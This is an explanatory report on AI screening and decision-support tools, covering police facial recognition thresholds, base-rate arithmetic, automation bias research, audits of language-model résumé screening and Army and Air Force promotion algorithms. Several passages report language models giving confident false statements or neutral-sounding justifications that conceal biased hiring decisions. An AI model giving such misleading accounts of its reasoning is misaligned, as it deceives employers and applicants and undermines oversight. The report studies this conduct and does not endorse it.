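# AI for screening people, finding patterns in intelligence and supporting military decisions, and the risk of relying on it too much

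## How screening and decision-support systems work, and where people check them

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants. Armed forces use them to sort service records and to propose targets and plans, and intelligence services use them to search through more messages, images and movements than their analysts could review. In most of these settings a person has to approve the output before it takes effect, an arrangement called "human in the loop". It guards against the system's errors only when that person notices them, and psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s found that people often miss them.

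These systems do three different jobs. Screening means putting every member of a group through the same test to pick out a few. For example, software might score 2,000 job applications and pass the top 200 to a recruiter. Pattern recognition means looking for connections in large amounts of data. Software might pick out three phones that travel the same road every Thursday night, and an analyst then has to work out whether they belong to smugglers or delivery drivers. Recommendation means proposing an action. Software might compare routes for a supply convoy and recommend the northern one. The recruiter only has to judge whether an applicant fits the job, but the officer who checks the convoy route also has to consider routes the software did not show.

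### Why organisations adopt them

The most obvious reason to use these systems is the volume of material. One person who spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 files would need almost 17,000 hours, or about nine working years. Armed forces also care about speed. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, commanders are interested in these systems because they need to combine a lot of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions based on it. Scoring models with fixed settings are also consistent, giving the same file the same score every time, which a tired panel of readers may not do.

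People also make many mistakes without automated aids. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on experiments with such aids, Skitka describes students doing a simulated flight task. Without an aid, they responded correctly to about 72 of 88 routine events. With an aid that gave correct prompts for those events, they responded correctly to 83. An organisation can have a good case for using software it knows makes mistakes if its staff would make more mistakes without it.

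### One case, from camera to street

Most of these workflows follow the same steps: data, score, threshold, display, human review and action. Live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist, is a convenient example because London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish figures for each deployment. Reuters' *London and Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes one alert. In Victoria, central London, the system alerted an officer in a control van to a possible match. Nearby officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert related to court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

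The data in this case are a watchlist of about 17,000 people, mostly custody photographs. The software can correctly match a man to an outdated entry that should have been removed, and an officer who only compares the two faces will not catch the error. Military data have worse problems. CSET lists gaps in sensor coverage, enemy deception, and the scarcity of data about war.

Next, the software turns each face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the templates on the list. This score is easily mistaken for the probability that the man is wanted. Errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of ten false alerts in the Met's annual figures involved black people; the Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Accuracy can also differ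 between settings. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence on lie detectors, notes that the same test may work better in criminal investigations than in employee screening.

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which a system flags or advances a case. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, the value Britain's National Physical Laboratory recommends. South Wales Police also use 0.64 and require a full rationale from anyone who wants to lower it. Essex Police, who use software from Corsight AI, chose 55. These scores are meaningful only for the software that produced them, and no legal standard sets the threshold.

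The software then displays its result to an officer. The officer can disagree with it more easily if the screen shows two photographs side by side with a score than if it shows the word "match". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare Airbus and Boeing cockpits in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and conclude that a poor interface can lead even highly trained pilots to rely too much on automation.

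According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it, and no false alert in the previous year led to an arrest. A false alert can still do harm even without an arrest. The South West Londoner reports that after the system wrongly matched a man named Thompson, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents that were evidence against the match.

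The last step is deciding what action to take, which can vary even when a flag is correct. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records six hours on Ilford High Street in January 2026, during which about 18,285 faces passed the cameras. The system raised 12 alerts, and officers confirmed them all as true. Seven led to an arrest, two to another outcome and three to no action.

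### Scores and summaries

Facial recognition software of this kind is a classifier. It gives each face a score on one fixed question, and the threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, would summarise forty intelligence reports or an officer's service record as a page of prose, without a score or an adjustable threshold.

Checking a summary is different from checking a classifier. An engineer can run a thousand faces of known identity through a classifier and count the errors. A one-page summary may contain thirty statements, one false and another true but misleading, and may omit a fact that belonged there. CSET warns that language models can mislead users by presenting incorrect information confidently and by fabricating justifications. A reviewer can trace a false statement back to its source if the summary names one, but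 an omitted fact gives the reviewer nothing to trace.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines this kind of omission, in which a model working on one task leaves out safety-critical signals that it could otherwise report. In medicine, the paper argues, a clinician will probably not independently recover a finding that the model omits. This is a prediction from older research on people and automation, but it is plausible because the sure way to find an omission is to read the source documents, which the summary is meant to save the reader from doing.

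Some products give both a score and a written explanation. For example, a language model can read a résumé, mark it out of ten and add a paragraph of reasons. An employer can treat the mark like any classifier's score, setting a threshold and counting errors. The employer has to check the reasons separately, because they may not describe how the model arrived at the mark.

### Base rates, thresholds and the queue

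A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it misses. How many of each it makes depends on the quality of the model, the threshold, and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are what the system is meant to detect. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly.

Take 100,000 people of whom 100 are true cases, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose the system finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 90 people correctly and misses 10. One per cent of the other 99,900 is 999, so the reviewers receive 1,089 flags, and the precision is 90 divided by 1,089, or about 8%. The general formula is:

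precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The same system sorts 98,991 of the 100,000 people correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. But overall accuracy is close to useless for rare targets, because software that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate. If 10,000 of the 100,000 people were true cases instead, the same hit rate and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 91%.

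Someone then has to review the 1,089 flags. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each, enough to look at a screen and click, will finish in about 6 hours. With 10 minutes per flag, the reviewer can open the file and look for evidence that the software never used, but the work takes about 180 hours, more than four working weeks for one person. An organisation that budgets six hours has therefore chosen the quick look, regardless of its written policy.

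Moving the threshold changes the number of false positives, the number of false negatives and the length of the queue. The table uses the simple model from the National Research Council's illustrations, in which the scores of true cases and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | True cases found | True cases missed | People wrongly flagged | Precision | Review at 20 seconds | Review at 10 minutes |
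|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% | 1 hour | 28 hours |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% | 6 hours | 180 hours |
| Looser | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% | 28 hours | 850 hours |

Loosening the threshold from the example's setting finds eight more true cases and adds about 4,000 false flags, or 500 for each extra case. Tightening it saves about 150 hours of careful review but misses 20 more true cases. For a model of given quality, no threshold reduces both false flags and missed cases, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Whoever is responsible for the programme should make that choice rather than leave the software at its default setting.

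The National Research Council considered the same problem with lie-detector tests of government staff. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which is better than it thought polygraphs could achieve in practice. With a threshold that caught eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed. A stricter threshold cut the loyal failures to 39 but caught only two spies. The council concluded that if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed follow-up investigation and never be the sole basis for action against an employee. It noted that doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have a more accurate second test, whereas polygraph examiners have none. In any review queue, it likewise matters whether the reviewer has better evidence than the software had.

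The base rate affects the number of false flags far more than the other two influences do. The National Research Council calculated that there are about 1,000 times as many false positives for each true case found when one person in 1,000 is a true case as when one in two is. Improving the test has a modest effect by comparison. An appendix from the National Academies shows that, with the threshold set to catch half of the true cases, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the false positives per true case to about a third. A test can therefore work well for detectives who use it on a handful of suspects and still produce an overwhelming number of false alarms when their colleagues apply it to the whole workforce.

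A screen can produce very few false alerts even when few of the people it scans are targets. The Met's ten false alerts came from more than three million faces, a rate of about 0.0003%, and at that rate the 99,900 people in the example would produce less than one false flag. But it matters whether a percentage is a share of faces or of alerts. The South West Londoner gives a false-alert rate that fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, evidently as a share of alerts. And when hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past, even a system with a tiny false-positive rate can produce no correct alerts. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns against the technology.

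False negatives are harder to detect. The Met's log records true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but not wanted people who walked past unrecognised. In the worked example, the ten missed cases are among 98,911 people whom nobody reviews. A checker who picked files at random from this group would read nearly 10,000 on average for each missed case she found.

### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

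The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that reviewers will recognise a wrong flag when they look at it. Research on cockpits and control rooms gives reasons to doubt this. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, against the evidence of their own instruments, compared with only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

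Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, as the pilots did, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. Both can occur with simple software. Kahn and colleagues count the British Post Office scandal as a case of automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people trusted its figures over substantial evidence that they were wrong.

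*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on the same simulated flight task. According to Skitka's NASA report, eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and other instruments were always right.

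Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. The claim in the published abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it is true only of those twelve events. The aid is worth having if its errors are on routine gauge readings, but if they lead to a wrongly accused employee or a misidentified building, an average over all events is the wrong measure.

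Psychologists disagree about why people follow a machine when it is wrong. One explanation is that they trust it too much. The other, which Mosier and Skitka favoured, is that following the prompt saves them the effort of checking. Skitka's figures fit the effort explanation better, since her students followed the aid even though they put its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. Trust still plays a part, since earlier work by Skitka and colleagues found that belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when the contrary evidence was in plain view.

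Jovchevski and colleagues use these two explanations to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person never looks at the evidence that contradicts the output. In the strong form, she has seen that evidence and still defers to the machine, which seems to better describe Thompson's half hour with the police. Requiring reviewers to open the file addresses the weak form but may do little about the strong one.

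Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found it when people had several tasks and the manual ones competed with the automated one for their attention. Many reviewers work under these conditions, approving flags in between other duties. Later studies also found automation bias in single-task work such as reading scans. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

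The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in 2015. Studies have found that people may stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperforms them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction between the two failings to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called excessive reliance "misuse" and insufficient reliance "disuse". An organisation that trains its staff only to distrust the software risks making them reject good advice.

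The share of flags that are correct probably affects which mistake reviewers make, though this is an inference from the studies above. If only 8% are correct, a reviewer sees about eleven false alarms for every real case and may start dismissing flags by habit, including the real ones. When 99% are correct, false alarms are so rare that the reviewer may stop looking for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with current AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

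Jovchevski and colleagues count a bad approval as bias only if the reviewer could have consulted contrary evidence, and they exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. A reviewer with 20 seconds per flag and no access to the underlying file has no contrary evidence to neglect, so her errors would not count. Training her to be more sceptical would not help much, because she needs access to the file and ten minutes to review it.

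## Screening job applicants and their résumés

Recruiters typically spend about one minute on a résumé, according to *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026). An employer with thousands of applicants may use software to decide which résumés recruiters read at all.

### From résumé to rank

Screening software converts each résumé into plain text, picks out job titles, skills and dates, and turns the job description into a list of requirements. It then ranks the applicants by matching keywords, comparing the overall meaning of the texts, or asking a language model for a score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews these methods and notes that working systems usually combine several.

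Suppose an employer wants an engineer who knows SQL, a language for querying databases. A keyword rule searches each résumé for "SQL" and either adds points if the term appears or rejects the applicant if it doesn't. Anyone can inspect the rule, but it handles synonyms badly. If it looks for "SQL" as a separate word, it will miss an applicant who wrote "designed PostgreSQL tables", although that work requires SQL.

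Embeddings deal with this problem by turning each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then calculates how closely the résumé's list, r, points in the same direction as the job description's list, j:

similarity = (r · j) ÷ (length of r × length of j)

If only two numbers represent each job and résumé, a job at (3, 1) and a résumé at (6, 2) have a similarity of 1, the maximum. A résumé at (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.6 with the same job. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them stand for.

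In direct scoring, the employer gives a language model the job description and the résumé and asks for a score out of 100, a yes or no, or a choice between two applicants. Running a large model on every application is slow and expensive, so many systems use a cheaper method to pick a small pool and have the model rank only that. If the cheaper method leaves out a qualified applicant, the model never evaluates that person.

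None of these methods directly predicts how well someone would do the job. A keyword rule reflects a recruiter's guess about what the job needs. General embeddings measure how similar texts are in meaning, and embeddings built for recruitment are often trained on past applications and hires. A language model is trained mainly to predict text, and is then prompted to assess how suitable the applicant looks on paper.

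Developers use these substitutes because good data on job performance are scarce. An employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them, and only months later. Clicks and applications are plentiful, but Zhao and Wei point out that a person may not have applied for a job because they never saw it, didn't want it or thought they had no chance. One system in their review raised its click-through conversion rate by 17.29%, which is useful to a job site but doesn't show that employers hired better staff.

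Language models can also misread résumés. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, started with 14 résumés that each met every requirement for a particular job. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave them 210 résumés. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, evaluated each résumé 20 times. When asked whether particular qualifications were present, the best model detected 87% of the missing requirements and the worst detected 26%.

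How the question was asked made a large difference. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score for a software engineer's résumé from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it shortlisted every version every time when asked for a yes or no. Scores out of 100 were generally the most sensitive to such changes, but the same score meant different things in different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others. An employer who changes models and keeps the old cutoff may therefore get a very different shortlist.

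When comparing two résumés side by side, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time.

### How bias gets in

A tool that learns from past hiring decisions can learn the preferences behind them. The best-known example is an experimental tool that Amazon abandoned. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) cites the story as an example of how anecdotal the evidence of AI bias in hiring was.

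A résumé can still contain clues to an applicant's background after the name is removed. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés that had no identifying details and listed English as the only language. The résumés in each set differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. Language models inferred the intended ethnic or cultural background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest clues.

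However, a model that can infer someone's background may not use it. When Chen and Xiao asked models to score applicants' suitability out of 100, the scores for minority applicants and otherwise identical Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points. The models were fairly small and the jobs were all professional posts in Sydney, so other systems may behave differently.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how a model rates candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Advertisements with words like "competitive" and "decisive" led to lower ratings for women, and phrases like "seamless cultural fit" led to lower ratings for candidates who weren't White. But the prompts explicitly stated each candidate's gender or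 race, and in a follow-up test, this label proved to be the main cause. Most résumés don't state gender or race, so the effect is probably smaller in real screening.

### What name-swap audits have found

A name-swap audit sends the same résumé under different names and compares the results. Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively White names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

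In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested software that ranks résumés by their embeddings. According to Norton, they used more than 550 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, gave every applicant the surname Williams and changed only the first name. White men's names ranked higher than Black men's names in all 27 tests. With three models and nine occupations, each test appears to summarise many comparisons, so some résumés with Black men's names may still have ranked higher. Cutting the résumés down to a name and job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, which suggests that applicants with little work history are more exposed to this bias.

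Later audits of chatbot-style models have often found no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs of applications through each of 14 models. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. The change probably reflects how developers trained the later models, but the study included only one model from 2023, so it can't establish a trend on its own.

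Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models showed little bias when given simple prompts that warned against discrimination. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

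The models gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. They also became biased when the only clue to an applicant's race or gender was membership of a college's alumni group. Karvonen and Marks got better results by altering the models' internal representations of race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5%. An employer can't do this with a commercial model that it can only access over the internet.

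The newest evidence is more reassuring. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They fixed their main test before collecting data, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a racial or gender gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

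But Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. Their prompts lacked the details that produced bias for Karvonen and Marks, so an employer whose prompt describes its culture and demands the top 10% can't assume that these results apply. When applications differed only by name, the models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias, and always ranked the candidates as equal. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied.

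A badly designed audit can show a bias that isn't there. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two near-identical résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first or had more in it. When they were allowed to call a tie, seven of the nine models did so for at least 94% of the pairs.

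A model that shows no gap between groups on average can still score similar individuals very differently. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes. Yet one model gave an IT applicant called Pooja Nadar 55 and an otherwise identical Pooja Duraisamy 78, though it had scored them equally on a stronger version of the résumé. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some favoured the surname associated with a disadvantaged group. The cases are therefore better evidence of erratic scoring, which can still lead to an applicant's rejection, than of caste bias.

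Standard audits of race and gender also miss the advantage an applicant can gain by writing a résumé with the same model the employer uses to screen it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) compared 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became common with versions produced by several language models. Even after the study controlled for quality, models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% in the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

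The models' preferences between one model's text and another's were much less consistent. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the résumé or by combining its vote with those of smaller models. They tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so an employer should repeat the test on its current model.

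### Evidence from real hiring

Name-swap audits measure whether a tool treats similar applicants alike, but they don't compare it with the recruiters it would assist or replace. Field experiments in hiring can make that comparison.

Avery and colleagues advertised a web developer job in the United States and invited 726 applicants to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some applicants that AI would evaluate the answers and the others that a hiring team would. Among women, 52% completed the application when they expected human evaluators and about 69% when they expected AI. Among men, completion fell from 60% to about 48%. A separate survey suggested that women in technology expected less bias from AI.

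The researchers then asked people in the industry to assess the applications. These evaluators gave women substantially lower scores than men when they could see names, and equal scores when they couldn't. Showing the evaluators the AI's scores removed the gap even when names were visible. In the two experiments combined, AI more than doubled the share of women among the top-rated applicants. The study measured who applied and how evaluators rated them, so it can't show whether the AI picked better developers.

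Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tracked applicants after they were hired. They worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and their sample covered 70,884 applications. The company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters decided whom to hire after reviewing each applicant's interview and standardised test.

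Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. Recruiters gave AI-led interviews higher scores than their own, so leniency might explain part of the increase in offers. But lenient hiring should have brought in people who left sooner, whereas those who accepted offers after an AI interview were 6% more likely to last the month. The revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

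About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI is currently best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

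Both experiments used AI to collect or assess interview answers, so they are weaker evidence for software that only ranks résumés. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with four real vacancies, suggests that interviews provide information that résumés don't. Recruiters who saw reports from AI-led interviews chose candidates with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills than those chosen by recruiters who saw only résumés and their scores. However, AI had also assessed those skills, and only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed the interview.

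### A worked audit

An employer can check its screening tool by comparing how often the tool advances applicants from different groups. Suppose 600 people from Group A and 400 from Group B apply for a job, and recruiters later judge which were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants who advance | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Qualified applicants who advance | 120 of 150 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 |
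| Unqualified applicants who advance | 60 of 450 (13%) | 24 of 300 (8%) | 0.60 |

The adverse impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths guideline used in the United States, a ratio below 0.80 counts as initial evidence of adverse impact. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that the employer then has to show that its criteria relate to the job. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to advance 96 people from Group B, 12 more than it did.

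The ratio is easy to calculate from just the number of people who applied and the number who advanced in each group, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. Suppose only 60 people in Group B were qualified, and the tool advanced qualified and unqualified people at the same rates as in Group A. About 23% of Group B would advance, for a ratio of 0.78, even though the tool treated equally qualified people alike. Choosing applicants at random would produce a ratio close to 1 but would be useless for finding good staff.

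A low ratio may be due to chance when the sample is small. If 18 of 60 people advance from one group and 8 of 40 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but chance could easily produce that gap. With the 1,000 applicants in the table, chance is an unlikely explanation. An employer should also calculate the ratio for the whole hiring process. If a group passes each of three stages at 0.85 times the other group's rate, every stage meets the guideline, but the overall ratio is only 0.61.

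In the table, a quarter of each group is qualified, so a difference in qualifications can't account for Group B's lower selection rate. The tool's errors help to explain it, because the tool missed 40 qualified people in Group B and 30 in Group A, even though Group B had fewer qualified applicants.

This comparison depends on a fair judgement of who is qualified. If the employer bases that judgement on the tool's own scores or managers' past decisions, the test may repeat their bias. The employer also has to look at people the tool rejected, which employers rarely do. Recruiters can assess a random sample of rejected résumés without seeing the scores or names, though Chen and Xiao's results suggest that other clues to the applicants' backgrounds will remain. Neither comparison includes people who saw the advertisement and decided not to apply.

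### Signs of a failing tool

An employer can find some faults in a screening tool before using it on real applicants. It can delete an essential qualification from a résumé that meets every requirement and see whether the score falls and the recommendation changes. It can reverse the order of two applicants and see whether the same person wins. It can also change only the name or college, or have a chatbot rewrite the résumé without adding any facts, and see whether the score changes. The employer should run these tests with its real prompt and job description, and repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model.

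Other warning signs appear once the tool is in use. If almost everybody passes, the tool isn't screening, and its adverse impact ratio will look good for that reason alone. Most of the models in Chen and Xiao's study shortlisted every candidate. Two more signs are written reasons that cite a qualification that isn't on the résumé and a sudden change in the pass rate when the applicants haven't changed. The employer shouldn't rely on recruiters to notice a biased ranking. In a University of Washington experiment, participants followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

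The most serious failures are among the applicants the tool rejects. Recruiters can review a random sample of these applicants, and if they would have interviewed many of them, the threshold is too high or the tool is measuring the wrong thing. The employer can also advance a few randomly chosen low scorers and compare their interviews with those of high scorers, without telling the interviewers the scores. If the high scorers do no better, the ranking isn't helping the employer choose.

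## Screening service records for military promotion and command

Armed forces fill most senior posts from within, so their screening tools rank people whose careers they have recorded for years. The US Army's head of personnel told Congress in *On Meritocracy in the Military Services* that almost all of the Army's mid-career officers have to come from its own junior ranks (Stitt, 2023). If a tool wrongly holds back a good major, the Army can't easily hire another.

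### How a promotion board works

A promotion board is a panel of senior service members who read and rank files. The most important documents in an Army officer's file are the evaluation reports. According to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*, board members look at three parts of each report: a short narrative by a senior rater, a box in which the senior rater places the officer relative to others, and a similar box from the officer's direct rater. A senior rater can put no more than 49% of officers in the top box.

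Boards have little information for a career decision. Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* quotes a former officer who counted an average of 18 words in the most important passage of each report. Boards generally look at five reports, so the officer compared the whole record to two tweets.

Each board member gives the file a score. One member may give it a 4+ and another a 5+, and the board averages the scores, according to an answer in *What is the voting procedure criteria during DA centralized boards*, a discussion on a forum for service members. Ranking the files by score produces an order-of-merit list. For officers, the board then adjusts the list to the number of people each branch needs, and the nominations go through the Secretary of Defense and the President to the Senate.

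The Army also ranks its sergeants every year. Stitt explains that these lists influence who attends military schools, who gets which assignment and who may have to leave. Army Human Resources Command's *MILPER Number* (2026), a notice of one board's results, lets every sergeant the board evaluated look up their own ranking, including those it found not fully qualified. Competition for promotion can be severe. Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force selects 1,474 in the Senior Master Sergeant promotion cycle* (2026) reports that the Air Force selected about 11% of 13,315 eligible candidates.

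Software can check eligibility or remove weak records before the board meets. It can also score or summarise the files that members read.

### Eligibility and merit

Checking whether a soldier meets the rules for promotion is different from predicting how highly a board would rate that soldier. Whether the soldier has completed a required leadership course, for example, is a question with a right answer. If the software gets it wrong, a document is probably missing or out of date, and the soldier can send in the certificate. For this reason, MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, a commentary by a retired colonel, advises airmen to make sure that their records include every award and course.

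Points systems are almost as easy to check. For junior promotions, the Army ranks soldiers in each specialty by a promotion score. Personnel staff can open a dated breakdown of a soldier's points for fitness, weapons, awards and so on, according to a memo from Army Human Resources Command (2026). Someone had to decide how many points an award deserves, but anyone with the breakdown can check the sum.

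A prediction of merit is much harder to challenge. If a soldier disagrees with a model's low score for an evaluation report, no certificate will settle the matter. Developers can check the model's scores only against scores people gave, and people disagree with one another.

Marine Corps staff settle eligibility before the board meets, and members then vote on merit, according to Semper Admin Portal's *SNCO Selection Boards (SSgt and Above)*. Software that removes "uncompetitive" records in advance can mix these two decisions, and a rejected candidate may not know whether the cause was a missing course or a low predicted score.

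### The Army's command invitations

In 2023 the Army used a machine-learning algorithm to decide which officers to invite to its Command Assessment Program, a five-day assessment of candidates for battalion command. Previously, boards of senior officers read all the files to draw up the invitation list. The algorithm replaced eight of these boards and cut the work from 6–8 weeks to under 18 hours, according to *Army Human Resources Command uses machine learning algorithm to generate invitations* (McClure, 2023).

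The developers chose a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their results. Each tree sorts a report using simple questions, such as whether the senior rater ticked the top box. The Army trained the model on about 300,000 past evaluations, using only the narrative and the two boxes. DefenseScoop reports that the random forest was about as accurate as more complex models and easier to inspect, so staff could see why a report got its score.

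The model scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of a human score, but a file contains several evaluations. If a file has five and errors are independent, about one file in six will contain at least one evaluation that is off by more than half a point. Neither account gives the length of the scale or the number of officers whose invitation depended on such a difference. Federal News Network described an earlier pilot that was supposed to compare the software's results with those of a traditional board. That comparison would be more informative, but the 2023 accounts report only that the number of invitations was about the same as before.

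The team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night and sent the results to the Army's branches, which checked them on Friday morning. A general had the approved list by about 2 pm. The branches made a little more than a dozen substitutions, mostly, it seems, to nominate promising officers they thought the algorithm had overlooked. This kind of check works best for officers whom someone at headquarters already knows.

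### Predicting Air Force promotions from text

RAND, a non-profit research institute, has studied similar tools for the Air Force. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?*, Schulker, Lim and colleagues (2021) recommended using AI to support better policies, not to replace human decisions. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) then used the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores given by boards that choose officers for further education.

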